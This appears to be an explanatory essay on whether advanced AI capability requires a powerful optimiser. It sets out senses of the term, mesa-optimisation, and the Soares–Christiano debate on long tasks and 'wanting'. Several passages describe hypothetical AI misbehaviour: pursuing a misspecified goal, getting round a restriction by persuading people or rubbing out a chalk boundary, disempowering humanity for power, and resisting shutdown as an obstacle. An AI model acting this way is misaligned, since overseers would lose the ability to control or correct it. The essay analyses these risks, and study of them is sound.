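# Does advanced AI capability require a powerful optimiser?

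## What counts as an optimiser

In computer science, an optimisation algorithm searches for the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value. Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) use "optimiser" more widely, for anything that steers its own outputs, or the world, towards a narrow range of results. Many of their arguments about advanced AI assume that a system able to do most of what human experts do would have to be a strong optimiser. If so, worries about optimisers, for example that one with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it very effectively, would apply to any sufficiently capable AI. Critics reply that capability can come from learned responses, or that nobody could realistically build an optimiser as strong as the arguments assume.

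Part of the disagreement over whether advanced AI capability requires a powerful optimiser comes from different uses of the word "optimiser". Some authors use it for a system that compares alternatives internally, some for a system that reliably brings about a certain outcome, however it does so, and some for the perfectly rational agent of decision theory. The claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

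### Finding a route in three ways

There are several ways to find the best road route between two towns. One is to work out the best route for every pair of places in advance and store the results in a table, so that answering a question takes a single look-up. Another is a learned habit. A driver who has made the trip many times turns left at the church and right at the mill, with no map in mind. A third is to have a program search over a map. The program treats the map as a network of junctions joined by roads, starts from the first town, and keeps extending its shortest partial route until the shortest one ends at the second town.

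All three may give the same route on an ordinary day, but their routes differ when conditions change. Nassar (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks*, compared tables and searches on the streets of Kingston, Ontario. The table held the shortest path by distance between every two of the city's 3,305 intersections. A full table for Western Europe would need over a petabyte of memory, according to *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015). The Kingston table returned routes far faster than a search, but it contained no traffic data. With each stretch of road weighted by its congestion, the table's routes averaged 21.78 km over about a thousand simulated trips, and the search's averaged 19.31 km.

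Searching does not guarantee a better answer. Nassar also ran a hurried search that relied heavily on a straight-line estimate of the remaining distance, and its routes were worse than the table's, at about 23.5 km or more. A hybrid method stored the five shortest routes for each trip and scored only those five against the day's traffic. It averaged 21.36 km, slightly better than the table. Whether to call that looking up or searching is partly a matter of taste, and the same question comes up about neural networks.

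People also mix the methods. Psychologists distinguish habitually making particular turns at particular places from using a mental map, and *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* links the two to different brain regions. In the maze experiment of *Neural signatures of reinforcement learning correlate with strategy adoption during spatial navigation*, some participants followed their established route when they started on it and took the shortest path when they started elsewhere. None of the 27 participants relied on one strategy alone.

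A heuristic is a learned rule that gives a good answer in familiar cases without comparing alternatives. Machine-learning researchers make a related distinction between direct optimisation, which solves each problem from scratch, and amortised optimisation, which uses many solved problems to learn a function that outputs answers.

### Three senses of the word

An explicit optimiser is a system that internally searches through candidates for one that scores high on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give this definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and stress that it concerns the algorithm a system runs, not the system's behaviour. The map search qualifies because its candidates are partial routes and its objective is length. The table and the habit do not qualify, even when they produce the same route.

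Hubinger and colleagues needed the definition because machine learning can involve two optimisers at once. The first is training, which they call the base optimiser, and which searches for network parameters that score well. If the trained network also runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and its internal objective may differ from the one used in training. They illustrate this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced brains that plan for other ends, including having no children. They offer this as an analogy and say it would not hold up under close scrutiny.

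The definition is imprecise about what counts as search. Textbook algorithms generate candidate solutions, score them and refine them. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that humans often narrow a problem by its constraints before they consider any complete solution. Someone planning a distant trip knows that it will probably involve booking a flight and getting to an airport, almost whatever the destination. A researcher who looked for a list of complete itineraries inside such a planner would find none, but the planner would still be searching. Human search is also general-purpose, meaning that it accepts a wide range of goals as input and can be called again on subproblems. It is doubtful that people strictly satisfy the definition, since nobody has found an explicit objective function in the brain. This doubt weakens the claim that expert-level ability requires an explicit optimiser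 in the strict sense, because people have that ability.

A behavioural optimiser is a system that reaches the same kind of outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever happens inside it. This sense follows Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines an "optimising system" by three features:

- a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction;
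- a much smaller set of target configurations, towards which the system tends to move from anywhere in the basin;
- a tendency to keep moving towards the same targets when something disturbs the system on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer. Another is a crew building a house, who will put a wall back if someone removes it overnight. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Systems differ in how much disturbance they can recover from. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes unless a fence stops it. If a robot is added whose task is to get the ball down, the ball reaches the bottom despite the fence.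 Flint also asks how easily a small change gives the system a new target, which he calls retargetability. The driver's habit is much harder to retarget than the route search, where one need only type in another town.

By this test, the stored table can be a behavioural optimiser with no search inside it, at least when the disturbance only changes the car's position. If the table has an entry for every pair of junctions, a driver who consults it after each wrong turn will reach the destination from anywhere in the city, however often somebody moves the car. But if a road closes, some of the table's directions will become impossible to follow.

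Flint's test concerns robustness. An older measure, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), concerns how small a target the system hits. List the possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. Then

optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

If 1,024 routes join two towns and the driver ends up on the best one, the share of routes at least that good is 1 in 1,024, which counts as 10 bits of optimisation. Any route in the best 256 counts as at least 2 bits, and each further bit halves the number of routes that qualify.

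The number depends on choices that the formula leaves open. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what should count as a "random try". If absurd routes that circle the town twice are included, any sensible route scores highly. The preference ranking also needs a justification, because any string of thirty coin flips is a one-in-a-billion success for somebody who wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky accepts this and proposes treating something as an optimiser only when doing so shortens the overall description of what happens. For example, describing a coin that always lands heads doesn't require giving it a preference for heads. He also concedes that nobody can calculate the figure for most real problems. The measure doesn't take method into account, so the table and the search get the same number of bits whenever they pick the same route.

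The last sense belongs to decision theory. A utility maximiser is an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value under one fixed utility function, a function that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

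EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The agent picks the action a for which EU(a) is largest. Suppose the motorway takes 40 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes with probability 0.2, while the back road always takes 55. If utility is minus the travel time in minutes, the motorway scores −50 and the back road −55, so the agent takes the motorway. If all that matters is catching a train that leaves in an hour, with utility 1 for catching it and 0 for missing it, the motorway scores 0.8 and the back road 1, so the agent takes the back road.

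The words "always" and "one fixed" make this definition hard to meet. In practice, an explicit optimiser finds the best of the candidates it considers, such as the five stored routes in Kingston. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) argues that the most we can justifiably claim for most AI systems is that they find the best candidate reachable under their actual constraints, without proof that no better one exists. The definition of a utility maximiser does not allow for such limits, so evidence that a network searches is far from enough to show that it maximises a utility function.

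### Thermostats and bottle caps

The explicit and behavioural senses correspond roughly to a distinction in Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try out candidates, get feedback on each, and discard the bad ones, and only the final choice counts. A control process gets one path through the world, where every step has consequences and affects which steps are available later. Planning a route is selection, because the program can discard a thousand bad routes and lose only computing time. Driving is control, because a wrong turn uses petrol that the driver can't get back.

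A thermostat is the standard example of control without selection. It senses the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It is a weak behavioural optimiser because it returns the room to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Most thermostats explicitly represent their target, but they are not explicit optimisers because they do not compare alternatives.

Demski ranks systems from bottle caps up through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. A chess program does both selection and control, since it has one game to play and chooses each move by searching through many possible games. He thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere below chess programs, and he doubts that Hubinger and colleagues were right to leave control processes out of their definition. He acknowledges that the line between selection and control is blurry, and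 suggests that they may be better understood as two ways of analysing a system than as two kinds of system.

The bottle cap at the foot of the ladder was Demski's idea, and Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) uses it to argue against a definition on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. By that definition, a cap optimises for water staying in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimises his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a liver. Both conclusions seem wrong. The cap is a rigid object, and the optimising happened earlier, when a designer looked for a shape that would hold water. Similarly, the Kingston table is the result of more than four and a half hours of computing shortest paths. A trained neural network belongs with these examples until somebody shows otherwise, because training optimised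 it but it may not optimise anything when it runs.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap, because spilled water has no tendency to return to the bottle. He declines to classify the liver, because the person and the surrounding economy form an optimising system and no part of it need be "the optimiser". Filan wanted a definition that one could check by reading a system's code before running it, but in a later review of his own post he wrote that he knew of none. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behavioural tests nor probes of a model's internals measure goal-directedness objectively, and that they show only how well a formal model fits the system. That may be right, but experiments can still settle narrower questions, such as whether a network represents several future moves before it picks one, or whether a system still finishes its task after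 someone blocks the usual method.

### Where optimisation can sit

A modern AI product is more than a network, and optimisation can occur in four different places.

1. The training process. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts a model's parameters step by step to improve its score. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an explicit optimiser, though *Searching for Search* notes that not everyone agrees that gradient descent is a kind of search.
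2. The model's internal computation, between receiving an input and producing an output. Whether training tends to put a search there, and why it might, is much of what the dispute is about.
3. The written reasoning or the surrounding program. A language model can write out several approaches and reject the bad ones, or a program can collect many attempts and keep the best. Both spend test-time compute, meaning computation done on a problem after training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes programs that go further and search through possible configurations of the agent itself, which brings them close to a second round of training.
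4. The behaviour of the whole system, including the model, its tools and whatever checks and restarts it. Here only the behavioural sense applies.

An answer for one place does not carry over to the others. If a driver who relies only on habit has a passenger who reads the map, the two together find new routes, although the driver never searches. Likewise, a model that uses only heuristics could be part of a system that searches very well.

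### Capability without a goal

Advanced capability means performance at or above expert human level across most cognitive tasks, including long and unfamiliar ones. This definition does not specify how a system achieves that performance, or whether it is goal-directed, meaning that it steers towards something, when nobody has set it a task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly defines agency as consistent movement towards particular targets despite obstacles, without assuming desires or inner experience.

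A simple system can be capable without being an optimiser, and vice versa. A network that recognises faces is capable but, as Flint notes, is not an optimising system. A tree that grows back after being cut down to the trunk is an optimising system with no cognitive ability. These cases are weak evidence about advanced AI, because recognising a face is a short, familiar task and the definition of advanced capability requires long, unfamiliar ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that systems capable of such tasks must be optimisers, because complex real-world tasks "fundamentally require autonomous optimization under uncertainty".

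## The structure of the argument

In its standard form, the argument that advanced capability requires a powerful optimiser runs as follows:

1. Advanced capability includes solving hard, unfamiliar tasks.
2. Solving such tasks requires choosing among many possible plans by their predicted results.
3. A system that does this well enough is a powerful optimiser.
4. So any system with advanced capability is a powerful optimiser.

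Premise 1 follows from the definition of advanced capability. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, in which "requires" could mean logical or practical necessity. If it means logical necessity, the premise is false, because a large enough table of answers would solve any finite list of problems without comparing plans. But nobody could build such a table for the tasks in question, which vary far more than road trips do, or fill in the answers to problems that no one has yet met. The premise is more plausible as a claim about systems that people could build, but that claim needs evidence.

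Premise 2 also does not specify which part of the system does the choosing. If a surrounding program chooses, by keeping the best of many attempts, the conclusion applies to the model and that program together.

The words "well enough" in premise 3 imply a threshold, although the premise looks like a definition. The hybrid program in Kingston chose among plans by their predicted results when it scored five stored routes against the day's traffic, but nobody would call it powerful. The argument does not say how much more a system must do to count as powerful.

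### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

People reach the same conclusion in at least five ways, and some of them do not rely on the premises above. The quickest is to build optimisation into the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions and stated what they took to be the common core: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the "optimization power" concept. If this concept is right, a very intelligent system is by definition very good at bringing about outcomes.

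Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and no environment pays out more than 1 in total. The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

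Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a weight of 1/8, and a complex one with K = 10 and a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A mediocre generalist that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, 64 times as much. For this reason Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and could do nothing else.

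A high score does not require search. Legg and Hutter say that the definition places no limits on how the agent works inside, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the scale runs from the simplest reactive agents to theoretically perfect ones. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is an agent that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whichever action brought the most reward. It scores higher than Deep Blue because most environments have some regularity for it to exploit.

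They do show that looking ahead helps. In one of their environments, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting gives a small reward every turn. Climbing gives none, but sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times the reward for resting. The table agent considers only the next reward, so it rests except when it climbs by accident. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards climbs. But an agent with the fixed rule "climb whenever you are at the bottom" would do just as well on the slide without estimating anything. It would do badly in other environments, so the advantage of planning comes from the variety of environments. The definition cannot establish whether some large collection of learned rules could cover that variety.

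The definition also assumes a goal from the start. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent without any objective, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. In their framework the environment determines what earns reward, so the same agent plays chess in one setting and solves puzzles in another. Such an agent is quite different from one with a single lasting goal of its own, which is the kind many arguments about risk are about.

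*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats Legg and Hutter's definition as one of several rivals. The computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum, whom *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes, defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks to observers like an immense search space. Even this definition mentions search only from the observers' side, and the solver might simply know where to look. Yudkowsky's *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) divides optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that went into building the system. The Kingston table would score lower by that standard, since its good routes came from hours of earlier computation. Choosing between these definitions settles only how to use the word "intelligence", and leaves open what a system that passes every professional exam will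 do when someone blocks its way.

### Four other routes to the conclusion

The argument from the demands of tasks follows the numbered premises most closely. Long projects run into problems that nobody foresaw, so a system that finishes them must keep finding new ways to reach the same goal. Nate Soares concludes in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that such a system will behave as though it wants things. This makes it a behavioural optimiser. Stronger versions of the argument add that only a system that compares plans internally could behave this way.

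According to the argument from training, gradient descent may produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that runs its own search, because such a network may score best when designers reward success on many hard tasks. The research group AI Impacts lists a looser version in *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, in which training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody meant to create. The weak point is the assumption that gradient descent would find the best-scoring network. Gradient descent improves a network by small changes, so it might never reach one that searches, even if that network would do better.

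Another argument uses theorems about rational choice, according to which an agent whose preferences are inconsistent in certain ways can end up worse off by its own standards. On this view, competent agents come to resemble utility maximisers. AI Impacts' *Agency* describes a probable pressure to become more coherent "if you have preferences", so the argument does not apply to a system that has none.

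The argument from competition concerns the incentives of developers and buyers. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* concludes that systems which seek to satisfy preferences will often be more commercially attractive than "tool AI", which does not. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI also includes a separate premise about strong incentives to build systems that plan. If the argument succeeds, capable optimisers will exist. But it doesn't show that capability requires optimisation, because people might build optimisers for convenience even if something else would be equally capable.

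| Basis of the argument | Sense of "optimiser" in the conclusion | Capable systems covered | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of intelligence | Behavioural | All, by stipulation | No experiment; only a reason to prefer another definition |
| Demands of tasks | Behavioural, or explicit in stronger versions | All that finish long, unfamiliar tasks | A system that finishes such tasks but does not work round obstacles or, for the stronger versions, does not compare plans |
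| What training selects | Explicit | Most that come from training on varied, hard tasks | Highly capable networks in which learned rules demonstrably do all the work |
| Rationality theorems | Utility maximiser | All that have preferences and lose by being inconsistent | Capable agents that remain inconsistent at no real cost |
| Competition | Behavioural | Some, probably including the most capable | Tools that match optimisers in ability, price and convenience |

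The arguments in the rows do not combine into a single argument. Even if the demands of tasks make every capable system a behavioural optimiser, and the theorems show that perfectly consistent agents maximise utility, it doesn't follow that every capable system maximises utility, because a system can be very persistent and still be quite inconsistent. Finding a search procedure inside one network is also not evidence about systems that get the same results by other means.

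### Three claims that cannot all be true

Another way to see the structure is to set out three claims, each of which has some appeal:

- Advanced capability is attainable.
- Advanced capability requires a sufficiently powerful optimiser.
- Sufficiently powerful optimisers are unrealistic.

If "optimiser" has the same meaning and "sufficiently powerful" has the same threshold throughout, at least one of these claims is false, because a capability that requires such an optimiser is attainable only if the optimiser can be built. The list is meant for sorting positions, and few people would knowingly accept all of it.

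Soares and others who worry about powerful optimisers deny that such optimisers are unrealistic. People who think that learned responses are enough deny that advanced capability requires a powerful optimiser. Eric Drexler also denies this, at least if the optimiser has to be a single general agent, since he suggests that many narrow systems, each doing its own task, could together amount to superintelligence. Those who doubt that machines will reach expert level across most cognitive work deny that the capability is attainable.

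The example of human beings makes it hard to claim both that advanced capability requires a sufficiently powerful optimiser and that such optimisers are unrealistic. No single person is an expert at most cognitive tasks, but a large university comes close. If that level of ability requires a sufficiently powerful optimiser, then the university is one or contains some, so such optimisers exist. If neither universities nor their staff are optimisers of the relevant kind, then the ability doesn't require one. Someone could reply that a machine would have to reach the same level by a different route, but that would need a separate argument.

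The conflict often stays hidden because the word "optimiser" changes meaning between sentences. Someone may agree that any capable system must be an optimiser, meaning something that reliably gets results, and then say that real optimisers are a fantasy, meaning agents that compute the expected utility of every possible action. These statements may both be true, but they don't show that capable AI is safe, because a system could get results reliably enough to be dangerous while falling far short of the ideal in decision theory. AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's measure, is an example of such an ideal, and no computer can run it. But we can infer little from this about the agents just below it on the scale.

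The slide can also go in the other direction. Suppose someone shows that a good assistant keeps working on an assignment when a website is down or a file is missing. This is evidence that the assistant persists within an assignment, but not that it ranks all possible futures or cares about anything once the assignment is over. Someone who calls the assistant an optimiser because of this may then conclude, without support, that it would resist being switched off, on the grounds that a utility maximiser with almost any goal achieves less when it is off.

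The threshold for "powerful" can shift in the same way. In the claim about what capability requires, the word may mean able to run a research project, while in the claim about what is realistic it may mean able to take over the world.

### How much optimisation the risk arguments need

Some arguments about risk assume a powerful optimiser. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one of their examples, an AI learns to maximise the number of smiling humans, then finds that filling the solar system with microscopic pictures of smiling humans satisfies its instructions better. They call the extreme case Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its weak version is that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction.

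They lay out a representative argument for the law in four steps:

1. Our attempts to specify what we value will be imperfect, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to capture formally.
2. An agent with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Disruption on an extreme scale would kill everyone, because people depend on their environment to survive.
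4. Restrictions on the agent will by default fail if it is powerful enough, because the world offers many ways round them.

To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot without those orders, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers had not thought of.

Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true. They assume agents capable of "arbitrarily powerful optimisation" and remain agnostic about whether such agents are realistic. They add that the necessary amount of optimisation "need not be achievable in practice". *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* likewise allows that a person can accept the law and still doubt that AI is dangerous, because optimisation of the required strength may be unachievable.

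The argument therefore needs a link between the assumed agent and the systems that companies build, and the claim that capability requires a powerful optimiser is meant to provide it. Whether it does depends on the amount of optimisation involved. Under the weak version of the law, each goal becomes fatal at some amount of optimisation. Under a stronger version, there is one amount beyond which virtually every goal is fatal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one goal becomes deadly at 100 bits of optimisation and another at 10,000, and that advanced capability takes 500. A capable system would then be catastrophic with the first goal but not with the second. The weak version could be true even if every real goal resembled the second. To infer danger from capability, one needs to know that capability requires at least as much optimisation as it takes to make the system's actual goal dangerous,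 and nobody has measured either amount.

Theory may not settle the question soon. Kovarik and colleagues list conditions that a formal model must meet before it can test their argument. Among other things, the agent must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and the model must include outcomes that represent human extinction. A model in which the agent just chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" would be useless. Each condition makes the model more complex, and they suspect that rigorous analysis could be extremely difficult. Experiments might require building the systems in question. So even if someone proved that capable systems are strong optimisers, the step from there to extinction would still rest on informal reasoning.

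Other arguments for risk do not require every capable system to be an optimiser. AI Impacts sets out one that it calls "suggestive but not watertight". Its premises are that some superhuman systems would be goal-directed, that their goals would probably be very bad for people, and that such systems would win control of the future. AI Impacts says that whether the argument works is a quantitative question, partly because useful goal-directedness may be much milder than the zealous kind that makes optimisers frightening.

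A six-step argument about "capable optimisers" also concerns a subset of AI systems. A capable optimiser here is a system far better than people at things like planning, prediction and deception, which on some level knows its goal and actively pursues it. The steps are:

1. Capable optimisers can exist.
2. People will be able to build them.
3. It is very hard to predict whether a new AI will turn out to be one.
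4. The most advanced AIs are likely to be capable optimisers.
5. Capable optimisers have an incentive to disempower humanity, since power helps with almost any goal.
6. So people need a capable optimiser with acceptable goals before anybody creates one with bad goals.

A selection effect supports step 4. Suppose there are a hundred AIs, of which ninety-nine do only what their makers built them to do, while one aims to improve itself and gather resources, and is able to. That one is the most likely to become the most capable. If this is right, knowing that most AIs are not optimisers offers little reassurance, because the chance of safety can be lower than the share of harmless systems.

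This is a much weaker premise than the standard argument's conclusion, and capable systems that do not optimise are not counterexamples to it. But the thought experiment starts with an AI that can already improve itself, and whether anyone will build one is part of the dispute. It also leaves out progress in the other ninety-nine, whose developers will keep improving them, possibly with far more computing power than the self-improving AI can get. Improving intelligence may also be so hard that self-improvement stalls. Step 4 is plausible if self-improvement is fast and an AI can do it without its developers. Otherwise the most capable AI could easily be one of the ninety-nine.

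### Catastrophe without agency

On another view, catastrophe does not require the AI to have any agency. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that combine advanced capability with planning and an understanding of how power works, but a person could supply the planning and understanding. Suppose a state agency has an AI that is superb at breaking into computers and manipulating opinion but never sets itself a task. Officials decide whom to attack and when to hide, and the AI carries out their decisions. If the officials use it to seize permanent control over everyone else, the result for humanity could be as bad as if the AI had seized control for itself.

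Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small precedent, since it had no goals and people did all the strategic planning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls it conceivable that AI could lead even to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning.

One objection is that the officials and their AI together still form a powerful optimiser, so the agency has only moved. This seems correct in the behavioural sense, but where the agency sits makes a practical difference. Governments can use laws, access controls and police work against people who misuse a tool, and officials who direct an AI have to communicate with it in ways that others might detect. A person can also direct only a limited number of systems, which would not constrain an AI that planned for itself. If advanced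 capability turned out not to require an optimiser inside the AI, there would be less danger from AIs with bad goals of their own. The danger from people with bad goals might arrive sooner, however, because they would need only a capable tool.

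## The case that hard tasks require an optimiser

The claim that solving problems takes search is nearly as old as AI research. In 1975 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, which holds that systems built on symbols, such as computer programs, solve a problem by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. The search is "heuristic" because rules of thumb guide it, since no real machine has time to try everything. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that leads straight to it, so players have to generate moves and estimate where they lead.

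Newell and Simon called the hypothesis an empirical generalisation and did not claim to have proved it. Their own evidence also shows how little search an expert may need. Chess programs of the time examined as many as a million branches, while the strongest human players seldom examined more than a hundred, because a master recognises about 50,000 patterns that suggest good moves. A clever description of a problem can reduce the search even further. For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon suspected that finding such a description might itself require a search. They concluded that a system which knows enough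 can proceed directly towards its goal, but may face a long search when its knowledge runs out.

### Surprises in the middle of a task

A long task can be familiar at the start and unfamiliar a month later. Soares built a modern version of the argument on this in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He was answering people who had noticed that language models showed little sign of wanting anything, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the day were also bad at long projects, such as large pieces of engineering, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". His reasoning has four steps:

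1. Long tasks in the real world meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To finish such tasks reliably, a system must get round each obstacle and then return to its original target.
3. A system that brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles "wants" that outcome "in the behaviorist sense".
4. So a system that is good at long tasks wants things in this sense.

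Step 3 is a definition that matches the one for a behavioural optimiser. Soares makes no claim about feelings or internal mechanisms. He writes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Suppose a company gives an AI a year to open a factory. In March the supplier of the main machine goes bankrupt, and in June the city refuses a permit. The AI will probably still succeed if it finds another supplier, changes the design to satisfy the city and deals with whatever comes next. It would never open the factory if it reacted to the bankruptcy by taking up some other project. An observer who knows that the AI keeps working around obstacles can predict that the factory will open without being able to predict how. Soares finds the connection between succeeding at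 such tasks and wanting the outcome almost tautological, though he treats wanting as a matter of degree.

Soares had argued in an earlier comment that planning for every surprise in advance is infeasible. Such a plan would be one way to resist step 2, because nothing would then need to respond to events as they happen. But a complete plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every combination of results, and six experiments with ten possible results each give a million branches. The right response to a strange result is also often to rethink one's concepts, and a complete plan would have to include that rethinking even for results that never occur. It is much easier to write "do some experiments and think about what they show", but then someone or something has to do the thinking. Soares inferred that an AI that only gives advice would have to either recommend running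 a reasoner or keep receiving news and suggesting the next action. In the second case, he thought, calling it an adviser gives false comfort.

A commenter on his essay saw no problem with asking for advice repeatedly. Each morning the company could ask the AI what to do that day. The AI would only have to give a good answer, which it could learn to do without training on finished factories. In the commenter's example, a project lasts six months, and a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how well it seems to serve the long-term objective. The AI might come to aim at the reviewer's approval, or just at a good next action, while the project still moves forward. The commenter compared this to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. The commenter accepted that the method might perform much worse than training on final results, but final results are hard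 to collect.

This reply weakens the conclusion about the AI model but not the one about the larger system, because the company, its manager and the AI together still return to the factory after every setback.

### How strong the link is

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but thought that Soares overstated the link with long tasks. He thought a system that earns high reward across many contexts is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. This tendency would grow with general competence, whether the tasks were long or short.

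Soares's and Christiano's views differ on what counts as evidence. If AI systems start to want things only when they become able to do long tasks, then we learn little from the absence of wants in a language model that can't do such tasks. On Christiano's view, every newly trained model is informative. He added that AI systems were already handling longer and longer tasks, so their apparent lack of wants should count against Soares's prediction. He asked Soares to name a task that AI would not be able to do until it started to want things.

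A defender of Soares answered with a test that Soares had suggested in another discussion. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it came up with ideas that people had later. This would be a demanding test of original thought, but it fits the argument poorly because a system answering a question faces no obstacles, so it could pass without having to recover from one.

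Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that judges in blind comparisons preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If so, he was 85% confident that AI could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Together these give about a 60% chance that an AI without general goals that persist across situations could do a long creative task well. Turner expected most agency to come from surrounding programs that prompt a model to plan, criticise, act and review in a loop.

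Turner admitted that he could not define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Another commenter thought that how to define it was almost the whole disagreement, and that science was not ready to draw the line between tools and agents, just as it once could not say what separates living from non-living matter. Turner answered that a bet needs only human judges, such as a random sample of AI researchers. He also asked what Soares had looked at to conclude that GPT did not want things. The challenge is fair because Soares's essay starts from that observation. But Soares's definition does suggest a test, which is to put varied obstacles in front of a system and record whether it still reaches the same outcome.

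### Goals supplied by a prompt

Christiano's other objection is that an AI may be very good at answering "Which action would lead to X?" without pursuing X. One test is to ask it how to bring about a different outcome. If the company's AI gives excellent advice on opening the factory, and then gives a rival equally excellent advice on keeping it closed, its skill lies in predicting which actions lead to which outcomes, and whoever asks the question supplies the goal.

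One of Soares's defenders replied that a goal supplied by a prompt still counts. On this view, a language model with suitable training and instructions, running in a program that lets it act repeatedly, does want things, though less strongly than a person does. Soares had claimed that ability on long tasks correlates with wanting, not that the wanting would be hidden or hard to control. The defender proposed settling whether that correlation holds before arguing about whether people will be able to see and change what capable systems want.

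Christiano thought this definition was too broad. Language models could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked to achieve something, so they already wanted things under this definition. He could not see what Soares meant by saying that they didn't. People who say that language models lack wants usually mean that the models have no preferences about their own training and no preferences that stay coherent over time. The usual arguments about risk depend on preferences of this kind, and assume that people can neither control nor test what an AI wants. But people have a good deal of control if they can change an AI's goal by changing the prompt. Christiano therefore objected that the argument equivocates, because it draws conclusions that require a stronger sense of "wanting" than the one it establishes.

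The defender's definition is consistent, and it is the better one for asking what long tasks require. Under this definition, however, step 4 establishes much less about danger. An AI pursuing a prompted goal can still cause harm while the prompt is in force, for instance by bribing the official who refused the permit. But concluding that an AI would have secret aims of its own requires further premises about how it came to have them.

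### From persistence to resisting shutdown

Soares supplies one such premise, which he says he supports with even less argument than the first part. To do well on long tasks, a system needs some target, but not necessarily the one its makers intended. Like Hubinger and colleagues, Soares points to evolution, which left people with desires other than passing on their genes. An AI might similarly acquire a mix of goals that were only correlated with success in training. Soares warns that once the AI is good at overcoming obstacles in general, people who try to shut it down will be another obstacle for it to overcome.

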